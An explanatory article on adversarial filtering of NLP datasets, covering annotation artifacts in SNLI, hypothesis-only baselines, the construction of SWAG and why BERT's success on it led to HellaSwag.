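# Adversarial filtering of datasets: SWAG, its successors, and the cost in diversity and size

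## Why datasets contain cues that give the answer away

Adversarial filtering uses trained models to find the parts of a dataset that a model can get right from superficial cues, then replaces or removes them. *Swag* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to build a multiple-choice test of commonsense inference, replacing easy wrong answers with harder ones. AFLite, a later and lighter procedure, deletes whole examples from existing datasets. Researchers disagree about whether filtering produces a better dataset or only one that defeats the models used in the filtering. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) presents AFLite's output as both an upgraded benchmark and better training material. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) objects that collecting examples on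 which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

### Two kinds of test question

Much of the work on filtering concerns two language tasks. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and judges whether the second follows from the first. The label is *entailment* if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, *contradiction* if it makes it definitely false, and *neutral* if the hypothesis could be either. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral.

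A multiple-choice commonsense question gives a short situation and several ways it might continue. Only one is right, and the wrong ones are called distractors. One question in SWAG, the dataset that Zellers and colleagues built, begins with a woman on stage who takes a seat at the piano. In the correct ending she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", while one of the three distractors has her in the crowd, watching the dancers. The opening sentence doesn't include what comes next, so a reader has to know what pianists do once they sit down.

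### How crowd workers leave cues

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, which about 2,500 workers wrote on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The method was cheap enough to yield 570,152 sentence pairs, about a hundred times as many as any earlier resource of its type. Bowman and colleagues also had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs, and in 98% of these at least three of the five labels agreed. This agreement shows that the labels are mostly right, but not whether someone could guess them without seeing the original caption.

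People who have to write hundreds of false captions fall into habits, and the habits differ by label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured these habits by calculating, for each word in the hypotheses, the share of its occurrences that fall under each label. With three equally common labels, a word that carried no information would score about 0.33 for each.

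| Word in the hypothesis | Label it points to | Share of occurrences under that label | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | contradiction | 1.00 | 52 |
| sleeping | contradiction | 0.88 | 108 |
| cat | contradiction | 0.84 | 49 |
| tall | neutral | 0.93 | 44 |
| because | neutral | 0.83 | 23 |
| instrument | entailment | 0.90 | 20 |

Most of these cues have a simple explanation. Photo captions describe activities, and the quickest way to contradict one is to say that the person is asleep. Cats appear in contradictions probably because many of the photos show dogs, according to Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. To write an entailment, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". To write a neutral sentence, they added a reason or an adjective that the caption neither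 supports nor rules out. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions primed some of these choices, since the sample answers contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause. Length is also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

A *cue* is a feature that predicts the correct label in a dataset but isn't part of the skill the dataset's makers want to test. Papers also call it an "annotation artifact" or "spurious bias". The line between cues and genuine evidence is not sharp. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, point out that one could call the word "not" a genuine sign of contradiction, but nobody would say that about "cat". A cue also doesn't make any single example wrong. "The man is sleeping" does contradict a caption in which he inspects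 a uniform, but sleep and contradiction appear together too often across the dataset.

To measure how much such cues help a model, Gururangan and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf classifier, fastText, on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. fastText treats a text as an unordered bag of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, where always choosing the most common label (the majority baseline) gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with premises from several genres, it reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against a baseline of about 35%. In the same year, Poliak and colleagues got 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network and repeated the experiment on nine other datasets. Their model beat the majority baseline on six of the ten. The margins were widest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written for the purpose.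 On three of the five datasets for which people had only judged existing pairs, the model defaulted to the most common label.

One of the six successes was on a dataset about the properties of participants in events, where the hypothesis-only model could tell that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. The model had learned this knowledge about the world in training, and Poliak and colleagues hesitate to call that the same kind of flaw. A high score without the premise proves that the premise was unnecessary, but finding out whether the model used a writing habit or a fact requires a closer look at the words.

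Gururangan and colleagues then asked whether full NLI models, which do see the premise, rely on the same cues. They split the SNLI test set into *easy* examples, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and *hard* ones, which it had not. The best of the three models they tried scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, for 86.5% overall. It was using more than the cues, since a model that used only those would have failed nearly all the hard examples. But roughly seven in ten of its correct answers were on easy examples, which the overall score does not show.

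Replacing the workers with a language model does not remove these habits. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes classifiers trained on SNLI hypotheses and then tested on hypotheses written by GPT-4. The stronger one scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on the GPT-4 data, so the cues it had learned from human-written sentences worked even better on the generated ones. GPT-4's training data may have included SNLI, which would explain part of the resemblance. Eleven years after SNLI appeared, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction in a hypothesis-only model. Its method gives cue-heavy examples less weight in training instead of deleting them.

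Commonsense tests had already shown the same weakness. In the Story Cloze Test, a model reads four sentences of a story and chooses between a right and a wrong fifth sentence. Its makers had the same person write both endings, and nine baseline models scored close to chance. Yet in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) reached 72.4%, where guessing gives 50%, with a linear classifier that used only the style of the endings. That was 2.3 points below the best system of the time. People write differently when asked to write something that does not fit, and the wrong endings were slightly shorter, with fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates".

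In an *answer-only test*, a model gets only the answer options, or in NLI only the hypothesis, without the question or context that should determine the answer. If it beats chance, the text it was given contains cues to the correct answer.

### Why a held-out test set hides the problem

Machine-learning researchers already guard against one kind of false success, memorisation. They randomly split a dataset into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which it does not see until the end. A model that has only memorised its training examples will fail on the test set. SNLI has 550,152 pairs for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing, and no photo caption occurs in more than one of the three sets.

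Testing on new sentences doesn't remove the cues, because the same pool of workers wrote those sentences for the same task under the same instructions. The word "sleeping" therefore points to contradiction in the test set as well. A model that has learned this association answers correctly there too, and its score looks like evidence of understanding.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned where the shapes were, not what they looked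 like. Rules based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the original pictures equally well, so testing on more pictures from the same source could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

An *in-distribution* test set comes from the same source as the training data. Researchers collect an *out-of-distribution* test set separately, so its cues are likely to differ, which can let them distinguish a model that relies on the cues from one that has learned the task. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built an out-of-distribution test for NLI in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI had learned to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge",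 but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 examples support the rule and only 261 contradict it, so a model that follows it makes few errors in training.

Their test set, HANS, contains equal numbers of cases where this rule and two narrower versions of it give the right answer and the wrong answer. All four models they tested had scored well on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, the models were nearly perfect where the rules give the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% where the rules give the wrong one. Guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, got none of the cases with swapped subject and object right.

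An answer-only test could not have found this cue, because it lies in the relation between the two sentences and in neither alone. HANS can also miss cues, since McCoy and colleagues generated it from templates aimed at three rules they had thought of beforehand. Passing it would show only that a model does not rely on those three rules.

### Two aims, and the older remedy

Cues in a test set inflate scores, and in a training set they reward models for learning a rule that fails on other data. Filtering therefore aims to produce both a harder test and a better training set, and each aim needs its own evidence.

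If filtering is meant to produce a harder test, lower model scores are not enough to show that it worked. People must still be able to answer the remaining questions, and those questions must still cover the skill being tested. Bowman and Dahl particularly doubt that the questions still cover the skill, because filtering can remove whole kinds of language that the adversary, the model that decides what to filter out, already handles well. If filtering is meant to produce a better training set, the evidence has to come from out-of-distribution tests that compare a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on a random subsample of the same size. Without that control, nobody can separate the effect of filtering from the effect of having less data.

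Gururangan and colleagues give an example in which filtering makes a test harder but creates a new cue. Suppose someone deletes from SNLI every contradiction that contains the word "no". Models that relied on the word will do worse on what is left. But "no" now occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so a model trained on the remaining examples will learn to treat it as a sign against contradiction, which is more misleading than the original cue. Gururangan and colleagues add that models also learn real things from easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal.

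Before filtering, researchers corrected cues by hand, usually by collecting more data. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) did this for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures and seldom asked about things that were not there, so for questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the picture scored 87%. For each question, Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 similar pictures and had them choose one that would change the answer. This almost doubled the dataset. A model that saw only the question still scored 43.0%, down from 48.2%, while always giving the most common answer scored 24.0%. For 22% of the questions the workers found no suitable picture, sometimes because the answer rarely varies, as with the color of a banana.

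Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) made a similar repair to the Story Cloze Test in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*. They collected new stories under stricter rules, which required the two endings to be nearly equal in length and barred workers from making an ending wrong just by inserting "not". The accuracy of their endings-only classifier fell from 71.5% to 64.4%, still well above chance, and they attributed the rest to "hidden patterns". Their analysis of the old data suggests why the repair was only partial. The classifier scored 50.3%, no better than guessing, when it used length, sentiment and sentence complexity, the differences a person would think to look for. It scored 69.7% when it used counts of short word sequences.

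Even a complete list of suspicious words would miss cues that come from combinations of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with four training phrases for a sentiment classifier: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once under each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs would leave the same problem with three-word phrases. Le Bras and colleagues call corrections by hand "top-down", since they reach only the biases that designers can recognise and enumerate. They offer filtering as a "bottom-up" alternative, in which a trained model is used to find the biases.

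## How SWAG was built by replacing easy wrong answers

SWAG (Situations With Adversarial Generations) applies this bottom-up idea to the wrong answers of a multiple-choice test. Zellers and colleagues wanted a large set of questions about what happens next in everyday scenes, without the patterns people introduce when they invent wrong answers. They used a language model to write about a thousand wrong endings for each question, trained classifiers to tell these from the real ending, and replaced the ones the classifiers identified. The question and its correct answer stayed unchanged, whereas AFLite deletes whole examples.

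### Turning video captions into questions

Each question starts from two consecutive captions of one video, such as "The mixer creams the butter" and "Sugar is added to the mixing bowl". A parser, which finds the grammatical parts of a sentence, splits the second caption into its noun phrase ("Sugar") and its verb phrase ("is added to the mixing bowl"). The question is "The mixer creams the butter. Sugar ...", and the verb phrase is the correct ending. Zellers and colleagues write the context as a pair *c* = (*s*, *n*), where *s* is a complete sentence and *n* is the noun phrase that opens the next one. The model has to choose among four verb phrases and is not given the video.

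Captions have an advantage over endings written for a test. The second event in a pair of captions actually followed the first, so it is physically possible, and the person who described it was not trying to write a right or wrong answer.

The captions came from two collections. ActivityNet Captions describes YouTube clips of 203 kinds of activity, such as gymnastics or playing the guitar. It has about 20,000 videos with an average of 3.65 sentences each, according to *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos* (2017). Each sentence describes a particular stretch of its video. The Large Scale Movie Description Challenge (LSMDC) consists of film scripts and audio description, the spoken narration for visually impaired viewers. It has 118,114 sentences from 202 films, according to *Movie Description* (Rohrbach, Torabi and colleagues, 2016).

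Neighbouring captions in a film can describe events far apart in time, so Zellers and colleagues left out any pair separated by more than 25 seconds. They also dropped sentences that were very short, contained rare words or had no verb phrase. They considered a third collection, Visual Madlibs, in which crowd workers had guessed what might happen after a picture, but a classifier could have used the differences in wording and tense between those guesses and the other captions.

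LSMDC replaces the names of film characters with "someone", which is why many SWAG questions are about an unnamed person. SWAG's video captions also describe more action than the photo captions behind SNLI, with more verbs like "pull" and "hit" and fewer like "sit" and "wear".

### A thousand wrong endings for each question

Because the filter rejects most endings, Zellers and colleagues generated 1,023 different ones for every context, or about 94 million for the 92,221 contexts in the finished dataset. They used an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes text one word at a time. They trained it first on a corpus of books and then on the video captions, so that its endings would resemble real captions in vocabulary and subject.

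A generator trained on a caption might reproduce its correct ending, so Zellers and colleagues divided the captions into five parts and trained five generators, each of which wrote endings only for captions outside its training data. They also avoided beam search, a common decoding method that keeps several partial sentences and favours the most probable one. Endings from beam search have unusually low *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, and a classifier could have recognised them by that alone.

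The results tended to be on topic but physically absurd. For the sugar question, one generated ending was "is using a red sponge to add eggs and parsley". Zellers and colleagues considered such endings ideal because people can reject them at once, but their vocabulary contains few clues that they are wrong.

This design replaces the cues that came from workers' habits in SNLI with cues from machine writing. People wrote SWAG's correct endings and a machine wrote the wrong ones, so any reliable trace of machine writing reveals the answer unless the filtering removes it. *PerCoR* (Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues, 2025), a Persian test of the same kind that builds on this method, avoids the problem by using the real endings of other questions as distractors. It tunes the selection to make a language model score as low as possible.

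### What it means for a dataset to be adversarial

A random train/test split hides cues because the same cues occur in both parts. Zellers and colleagues used this weakness to detect cues. If a classifier trained on one part of a dataset does well on the rest, it has learned some regularity that runs through the whole dataset, whereas if it does badly, whatever it learned does not carry over.

Their formal definition takes a dataset D of N examples, each with an input *x* and a label *y*, and a classifier *f* with adjustable parameters θ. The loss L measures how wrong the classifier's answers are. One removes a single example, trains the classifier on all the others, and measures its loss on the example left out. The average over all N examples is the quantity of interest:

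$$I(\mathcal{D}, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_{\theta_i^\star}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big), \qquad \theta_i^\star = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; L\big(f_\theta, \mathcal{D} \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big)$$

The starred parameters θ*ᵢ* are those the classifier learns from every example except *i*. A dataset is adversarial with respect to *f* if this average is high. Because the definition depends on the classifier, a dataset that is adversarial for a weak classifier may be easy for a stronger one.

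The definition also does not require that the questions make sense. If someone assigned the correct answers by rolling dice, no classifier could predict them, and the dataset would be adversarial for every *f*. A high value of I is therefore useful only with evidence that people can still answer the questions, which is why SWAG's construction ends with human validation.

For each context *i*, Zellers and colleagues had to choose a set A*ᵢ* of nine wrong endings out of 1,023, so as to make I as large as possible. There are more than 10²¹ such sets for each context, and the contexts depend on each other, because changing the endings of one changes the training data for all the rest. Finding an exact solution is infeasible. Training methods that improve a solution by small continuous steps do not apply, because an ending is either in the set or not. The algorithm therefore looks for a good choice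 by repeatedly swapping endings.

### The filtering loop

Every context begins with nine of its generated endings in use and the other 1,014 in reserve. The loop then runs as follows.

1. Split the contexts at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train the classifier on the 80%, so that it learns to give real endings high scores and generated endings low ones.
3. For each context in the 20%, find the easy endings. A generated ending is easy if the classifier gives the real ending a higher score.
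4. Replace two of the easy endings with endings from the reserve. A reserve ending may replace an easy one if the classifier gives it a higher score than the one it replaces.
5. Start again from step 1 with a new random split, until further rounds no longer lower the classifier's accuracy.

The split in step 1 is used only for filtering and is unrelated to the training and test sets released with SWAG. Because each round uses a new split, the finished dataset should be hard for the classifier however it is divided.

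Step 4 requires only that a new ending outscore the one it replaces. In explaining the algorithm, Zellers and colleagues describe a stricter condition, that the new endings are ones the classifier gets wrong, which would mean that they outscore the real ending. Under the actual rule, an obviously bad ending can be replaced by a slightly less bad one, and the classifier may still easily pick the real ending. The endings improve through many small swaps. The paper's plot of the process covers about 140 rounds, and with a fifth of the contexts up for change in each, a given context would have had its endings revised about 28 times.

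### One round on a single question

The table below follows the sugar question through one round, with three endings in use instead of nine to keep it short. The scores and the ending about the dog are invented. The other endings come from the illustration in the SWAG paper.

| Ending for "Sugar ..." | Status before the round | Invented score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| is added to the mixing bowl | real ending | 1.9 | stays |
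| is putting vegetable fruits | in use | 0.4 | easy, leaves |
| is using a red sponge to add eggs and parsley | in use | 1.1 | easy, leaves |
| is put on top of the vegetables | in use | 2.3 | outscores the real ending, stays |
| is placed in the oven | in reserve | 2.6 | replaces the red sponge |
| is poured over the dog | in reserve | 0.8 | replaces the vegetable fruits |

The real ending scores 1.9, so the wrong endings at 0.4 and 1.1 are easy and the one at 2.3 is not. "Is placed in the oven" scores higher than both the red sponge and the real ending, so the classifier now prefers another wrong ending to the real one. "Is poured over the dog" scores 0.8, higher than the 0.4 ending it replaces but still far below 1.9, so it is still easy and a later round will probably remove it.

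In the next round, the classifier trains from scratch on data that include the new endings. Replacing endings can create a new cue, just as deleting contradictions that contain "no" from SNLI would. The retrained classifier could learn this cue, mark the endings that contain it as easy, and start to remove them.

### Four classifiers that look only at style

The loop removes the cues that its classifier can find, so the choice of classifier decides what gets cleaned up. Zellers and colleagues combined four small models, each of which looks at a different kind of surface feature:

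- A small feed-forward network receives the lengths of the context and the ending, together with several perplexities from the generator. These include how predictable the ending is by itself and how predictable it is after the context. The network also gets the probability of the last word, because the generator stopped at 25 tokens and some endings broke off in the middle.
- A bag-of-words model averages the word vectors of the second sentence and ignores their order.
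- A convolutional network looks at runs of two to five neighbouring words in the second sentence.
- An LSTM reads the second sentence from both directions but sees only the 100 most common words. In place of every other word it gets the part of speech, so it can learn grammatical patterns but very little about the subject.

A final network combines the four models and gives each ending a single score. Only the feed-forward network gets information about the first sentence, and only as lengths and perplexities.

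For the first 100 rounds, Zellers and colleagues filtered with the feed-forward network alone to save computing time. By the end of that phase, this network could no longer tell the real endings from the generated ones, but the four models together still could, because endings that fooled a model of length and perplexity still had telltale words and grammar. The full ensemble's accuracy dropped substantially only after the other three models joined the filtering, from about 60% at the start to close to random guessing at the end. An earlier attempt to filter with simple perplexity rules had also left a dataset that models could exploit.

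The final near-chance accuracy shows that these four models can no longer separate real from generated endings. For the same reason, it is only weak evidence that a fifth model using different features would also fail.

Zellers and colleagues decided against including a stronger model that judges the meaning of the endings. They acknowledge that any event that is improbable in every context, such as "riding a horse using a hose", could also count as a cue. But recognising improbable events is part of the common sense that SWAG was supposed to test. Poliak and colleagues had faced the same difficulty with "Experts were sentient".

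Keeping common sense out of the adversary also helps ensure that the distractors are wrong. A classifier with good common sense would mark every clearly wrong ending as easy, and the loop would replace those endings until the only "wrong" answers left could well be right. Filtering on style keeps most of the absurd endings, so a model may still be able to reject an ending without reading the context.

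### What the crowd workers checked

After filtering, each context had nine generated endings. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the context with the real ending and five of the generated ones. They rated each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and chose the best and the second best.

| Endings | Best of the six | Second best | Neither | Likely | Unlikely | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
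| Real | 53.5% | 20.2% | 26.3% | 80.3% | 19.0% | 0.7% |
| Generated | 9.3% | 15.9% | 74.8% | 33.3% | 57.5% | 9.1% |

Workers ranked the real ending first or second 73.7% of the time, but in nearly half of all cases they preferred one of the five generated endings. They also rated a third of the generated endings as likely. This is understandable, since many things can happen after a person sits down or picks up a cup, but an unchecked dataset would have contained many questions with more than one reasonable answer.

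The rules for assembling a question dealt with much of this. Zellers and colleagues kept a question only if the worker ranked the real ending in the top two. They dropped the other ending in the top two and any gibberish, which left at most four distractors. If four remained, they set aside the one the worker had found most likely and used the other three. Contexts that failed went back to the workers with some of the unused endings in place of the bad ones. The surviving distractors had fooled the classifiers, and a worker had ranked them below the real ending. A distractor could still be a plausible continuation, as long as the worker preferred two other endings.

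When a worker ranked a generated ending best and the real one second, Zellers and colleagues added another question to the training set, with the generated ending as the correct answer. These 25,618 questions make up about 35% of the training set. In the validation and test sets, every correct answer is a real caption.

For the first thousand questions, several workers labelled each ending. Two workers agreed on whether an ending was best, second best or neither 72% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by luck and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43. Zellers and colleagues call this agreement high, which is generous for that value, and so had a single worker check each of the remaining 112,000 questions. They also removed workers who put the real ending in the top two less than 55% of the time over ten or more tasks. That rule excludes careless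 workers, but it also raises the share of real endings that reach the top two, so the 73.7% is partly a result of how they chose the workers.

The finished dataset has 113,557 questions. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Situations With Adversarial Generations* lists 73,546 for training, 20,006 for validation and 20,005 for testing, and the answers to the test questions are not public. The dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents a question, and the workers earned a median of $8.57 an hour. The cost stayed low because a machine did the writing and the workers only had to judge the results.

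One of the resulting questions, shown on the dataset card, begins with a man riding a motorcycle down a hall and into an elevator. In the correct ending, he leaves the building and rides into a casino, where he does tricks for a crowd. In the three wrong endings, he "looks at a mirror in the mirror", stops while "listening to a cup of coffee", or hands a bag to "someone's grandma". Few people would predict the casino, so a reader gets the question right mainly by ruling out the other endings, two of which are odd enough to reject without knowing about the motorcycle.

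### How models and people scored

Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25% right. Zellers and colleagues tested a range of models on the full question, and also tested each type on the ending alone and on the second sentence alone to see how well it did with less information. The figures below are test-set results for models trained on questions whose correct answers were the real endings. GloVe and ELMo both represent words as lists of numbers. GloVe gives a word the same numbers everywhere, while ELMo uses a pretrained language model to adjust them to the surrounding sentence. ESIM is a network designed for NLI that compares two sentences.

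| Model | Ending only | Second sentence only | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| fastText | 26.9% | 27.8% | 28.0% |
| LSTM with GloVe | 31.8% | 32.4% | 43.6% |
| LSTM with ELMo | 42.9% | 46.7% | 50.6% |
| ESIM with GloVe | not tested | 35.1% | 52.7% |
| ESIM with ELMo | not tested | 45.7% | 59.2% |

The best model, ESIM with ELMo, scored 59.2%. On a sample of 100 questions, a single crowd worker scored 82.8%, a majority vote of three workers 85.1%, a majority vote of five 88.0%, and the first author 85.0%. With only 100 questions, each human score could be off by several points, but that is much less than the gap of almost 30 points between the best model and the majority vote of five.

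SWAG also required something other than entailment. Zellers and colleagues used an ESIM model trained on SNLI to choose endings from its judgements of entailment, neutrality and contradiction, and it scored 36.1%. An ending seldom follows with certainty from the context, so most correct endings would be neutral in SNLI's terms.

The SWAG paper cites fastText's score as evidence that the filtering worked. This bag-of-words classifier had done well on SNLI without the premises, but on SWAG it scored 29.0% from the endings alone, four points above guessing, even with the additional training questions. The improvement is real, but fastText is a poor test for the remaining clues, because one of the four filtering models was also a bag of words and the last rounds of filtering selected endings that such models cannot tell apart.

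The LSTM with ELMo was a harder check because it was stronger than anything in the ensemble, and it got 42.9% from the ending alone. The same network got 31.8% with GloVe, so ELMo was picking up something in the endings that simpler word vectors miss. ESIM with ELMo got 45.7% from the second sentence alone, so about three-fifths of the lead over guessing that it had with both sentences did not depend on the first. Some of that lead may come from legitimate knowledge, such as the fact that nobody listens to a cup of coffee. The answer-only scores cannot separate such knowledge from traces of the generator.

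Other simple strategies failed. Always choosing the shortest ending scored 27.0%, so the human check had not reintroduced a length cue. A program that looked up causal links between verbs and objects in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, scored 26.0%.

### What the best model got wrong

Zellers and colleagues drew 100 validation questions that ESIM with ELMo had answered incorrectly and showed five workers the real ending next to the one the model had chosen. The workers preferred the real ending 94% of the time. In a little over half of the cases, they said the real ending fitted the situation better. They said the model's choice was malformed in about 18% of cases and implausible in any context in about 14%, and in 12% both endings seemed equally likely to them.

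Zellers and colleagues conclude that the model was already good at ruling out strange and implausible endings but lacked an understanding of physical situations. In one of their examples, about an old man in a small bumper car, the model gave a probability of 77% to the ending in which several people "get in the parking lot" and 7% to the correct one, in which they get stuck with other bumper cars. Answering correctly requires knowing that bumper cars don't go on roads or into parking lots, but ConceptNet's entry for bumper cars records only that they are vehicles.

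The error analysis supports a narrower conclusion. Almost a third of the reasons for the model's errors were that its choice was malformed or implausible in any context, so it had not mastered even those cases. A sample of errors also cannot show how the model found its correct answers, which may rest on knowledge, word overlap or traces of the generator. In one question it got right, a man is up a tree, and the model gave 97% to the ending in which someone "stands underneath the tree", the only one of the four endings that repeats the word "tree".

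Zellers and colleagues warned that "subtle artifacts still likely remain". Their classifiers used only stylistic features, mostly from the second sentence, and they suspected that the better models, especially those with ELMo, were already using artifacts the classifiers had missed. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, inspected the data independently and found repeated words, such as the mirror in the mirror, and other signs of LSTM text in the generated endings. Zellers and colleagues had suggested running the filtering again as language models improved, with a better generator and a stronger adversary. There was soon reason to do so, because BERT passed 86% on SWAG, as Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) report in *HellaSwag*.

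## Why BERT solved SWAG, and how HellaSwag was made harder

BERT is a neural network that Google researchers pretrained on books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding words and having the network predict them. Researchers can then *fine-tune* it for a particular task by continuing the training on examples of that task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018, *BERT*) fine-tuned it on SWAG only two months after the SWAG paper appeared. For each question, BERT processes the context with one ending at a time and scores each pair, and its answer is the highest-scoring ending. The larger version, BERT-Large, got 86.3% of the test questions right, 27 points above the best model in the SWAG paper and less than two points below the majority vote of five crowd workers.

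### What BERT needed from a question

In their 2019 paper on HellaSwag, SWAG's successor, Zellers and colleagues asked whether BERT had the common sense they designed SWAG to test, or had found cues their filtering missed. BERT-Large needed only 64 training examples to beat the 59% that ESIM with ELMo had reached with the whole training set. But it needed more than 16,000 to come close to human accuracy, and more examples hardly helped after that. If pretraining had already given BERT the relevant common sense, a few examples should have been enough to teach it the format. Zellers and colleagues therefore attribute much of the score to regularities that BERT picked up from SWAG during fine-tuning. The learning curve is weak evidence for this by itself, because extra examples can also help a model apply knowledge it already has.

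They then fine-tuned BERT-Large on versions of SWAG with information removed from the questions, and tested each model on validation questions altered in the same way.

| What BERT-Large received | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Context, and endings with their words in random order | less than 10 points lower |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with their words in random order | 60.4% |
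| Random guess | 25.0% |

Without the context, BERT kept about four-fifths of its advantage over random guessing. Trichelair and colleagues had independently run the same answer-only test, and their BERT scored lower overall (80.9% with the context and 70.0% without it) but kept the same share. BERT also adapted to endings whose words had been shuffled, which destroys their grammar and most of their meaning, although its pretraining had included no shuffled text. Given only the shuffled endings, without the context, it still scored slightly higher than ESIM with ELMo had on intact questions.

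Zellers and colleagues conclude that BERT is a "rapid surface learner" that mostly learned to recognise the style of the endings. The experiments support a slightly narrower claim. BERT was trained separately on each version of the questions, so the scores show how much of SWAG a model can answer from the endings or their vocabulary, not how the BERT trained on full questions answered them. Scrambled endings also keep some legitimate evidence, since "listening" and "coffee" are an odd pair in any order. Accuracy was 11.9 points higher with the context, so BERT did use it.

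### Why better filtering could not rescue the old endings

To find the source of the cues more directly, Zellers and colleagues reran the filtering loop on the ActivityNet captions with a stronger adversary, BERT-Large, in place of SWAG's four small style models. One run used candidate endings written by SWAG's LSTM, and the other used endings from OpenAI's original GPT, which they had fine-tuned for the purpose. BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75% on the LSTM endings but fell below 30%, close to guessing, on the GPT endings.

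The filtering loop stalls because it can only choose among endings that the generator has already written. As an invented example, suppose BERT gives a real ending a score of 3.0, and the LSTM's best ending for that context scores 1.5. The loop can replace a 0.4 ending with the 1.5 one, but BERT will still pick the real ending. If a few of GPT's endings score 3.2, the loop will eventually select them. Even a thousand candidates per question do not help if all of them contain a trace that the adversary can detect.

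This limit had not shown up in SWAG's original filtering, because the small style models could not detect what was wrong with the LSTM's endings. Filtering also fails when the generator is good but the adversary is weak. Zellers and colleagues found this when they used GPT to write endings for questions from a new source, WikiHow, filtered them with five different adversaries, and tested BERT-Large on each filtered set. BERT-Large did only marginally worse after filtering with SWAG's style models than before filtering. It scored 63% after filtering with BERT-Base, which has about a third as many parameters, and about 40% after filtering with BERT-Large itself. Adversarial filtering therefore needs a generator whose endings the adversary cannot reliably recognise, and an adversary about as strong as the models that will take the test.

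### Longer endings from a better generator

HellaSwag uses GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the adversary. Zellers and colleagues dropped SWAG's film descriptions, kept the ActivityNet captions, and added text from WikiHow, a website of how-to instructions. They collected 80,000 WikiHow passages, each with a context of up to three sentences and the paragraph that follows. Given the context, a model must choose the right continuation.

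Like SWAG, HellaSwag sampled its endings at random instead of using beam search. Each round started again from the pretrained BERT-Large and varied its learning rate and whether it distinguished capital letters, so that the endings would not suit only one training run. Sometimes BERT failed to learn anything and scored about 25%, which is also what it would score on a perfectly filtered dataset, so those rounds replaced no endings.

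HellaSwag tested WikiHow endings of one, two and three sentences. Before filtering, BERT scored between 70% and 90%. Filtering lowered its score to about 35% for one-sentence endings, 40% for two and 50% for three. Longer endings give BERT more evidence that a machine wrote them.

Longer endings help people more than they help BERT. ActivityNet endings average 13 tokens and two-sentence WikiHow endings average 41, so GPT has about three times as much text in which to make a mistake that readers notice. Hypothetically, if half of all 13-token stretches contained such a mistake, seven in eight endings three times that length would contain at least one. After filtering but before any human correction, people answered 93.5% of the WikiHow questions correctly and 60% of the ActivityNet ones. Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences as a compromise, within what they call the "Goldilocks zone",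 where GPT's text is long enough for people to find it absurd but short enough for BERT to miss the problem.

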